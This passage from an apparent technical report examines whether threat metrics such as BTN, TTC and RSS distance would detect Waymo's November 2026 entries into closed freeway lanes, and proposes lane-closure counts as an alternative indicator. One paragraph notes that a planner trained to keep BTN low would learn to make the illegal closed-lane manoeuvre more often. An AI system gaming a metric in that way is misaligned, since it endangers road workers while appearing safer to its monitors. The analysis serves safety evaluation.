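None of these documents appears to require that a threat metric be calculated independently of the perception system whose faults it might reveal. A developer could, in good faith, calculate BTN from the production object list and report a falling number of severe peaks. A regulator who wants to use threat metrics as evidence about learned components would have to ask how the underlying distances were obtained.

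### Waymo and the closed lanes

In November 2026, Waymo's driverless fleet had a fault that a monitor ought to catch. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which a highway patrol car holds back the traffic behind it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing recurring entries into zones where people were working.

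Waymo had already tried to fix this by recalling 3,871 vehicles after similar incidents in May. The recall notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), describes a 16 June update meant to detect construction zones and keep the cars out of them. In November the company issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where a person directs traffic (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

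According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury connected to the closed-lane problem. A monitor that counts collisions would therefore not have detected it. Would a threat metric have detected it?

Threat metrics would probably miss a faulty release unless the car came close to something. Suppose a car slips through a gap in the cones at 25 m/s, with a parked work truck further along the closed lane. With 8 m/s² of available braking, BTN is 0.13 at 300 metres and does not reach 0.4 until the truck is 98 metres away. If the car leaves the lane or slows down before then, the monitor in the earlier example would not log a peak. Headway, TTC and the RSS distance have the same limitation because they all depend on another road user or an obstacle nearby, so an empty stretch of the closed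 lane would look safer than the lanes with traffic.

The fault could even improve the threat metrics. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on the earlier recall, attributes the entries to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the earlier example of a car 30 metres behind a slower one, BTN is 0.21. If the following car moves into an empty closed lane, its BTN drops to zero. A monitor that used only BTN would record this illegal manoeuvre as a reduction in threat, and a planner trained to keep BTN low would learn to make it more often.

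Comparing production BTN with an independent BTN does not help either, because the mistake concerned what the cones meant, and distances do not contain that information. Both systems could measure every truck and cone correctly and produce low values that agree.

Workers close by would have triggered some metrics. The pedestrian metric from Gamerdinger and colleagues classifies anyone on the road ahead as critical if they are within twice the braking distance, or 78 metres at 25 m/s. A worker standing in the closed lane at that distance would trigger it even if the car was going to pass safely to one side. A worker behind a parked truck would trigger it less reliably, since the sensors have to detect a person before any formula can use the distance.

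Threat metrics are more likely to catch the fault in the other November recall. A car that drives off while a police officer is holding it at a junction may pass close to someone the officer has waved through. The post-encroachment time between the two would then be short, and a retrospective monitor could find it. If nobody is crossing, the same error produces no threat value, so the count would understate how often it happens.

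A better indicator for closed lanes would count how often the cars enter one. This count would be a safety performance indicator in the UL 4600 sense, but not a threat metric. Recognising a closure from its cones and signs usually takes a learned component, possibly the same one that failed. But road agencies announce many closures in advance, so an engineer could compare those announcements with the car's recorded position without using a neural network. This comparison would need an accurate map and corrected satellite positions precise enough to tell one lane from the next. It would miss closures that workers had moved or extended during the night, as well as traffic breaks, which patrol officers create on the spot.
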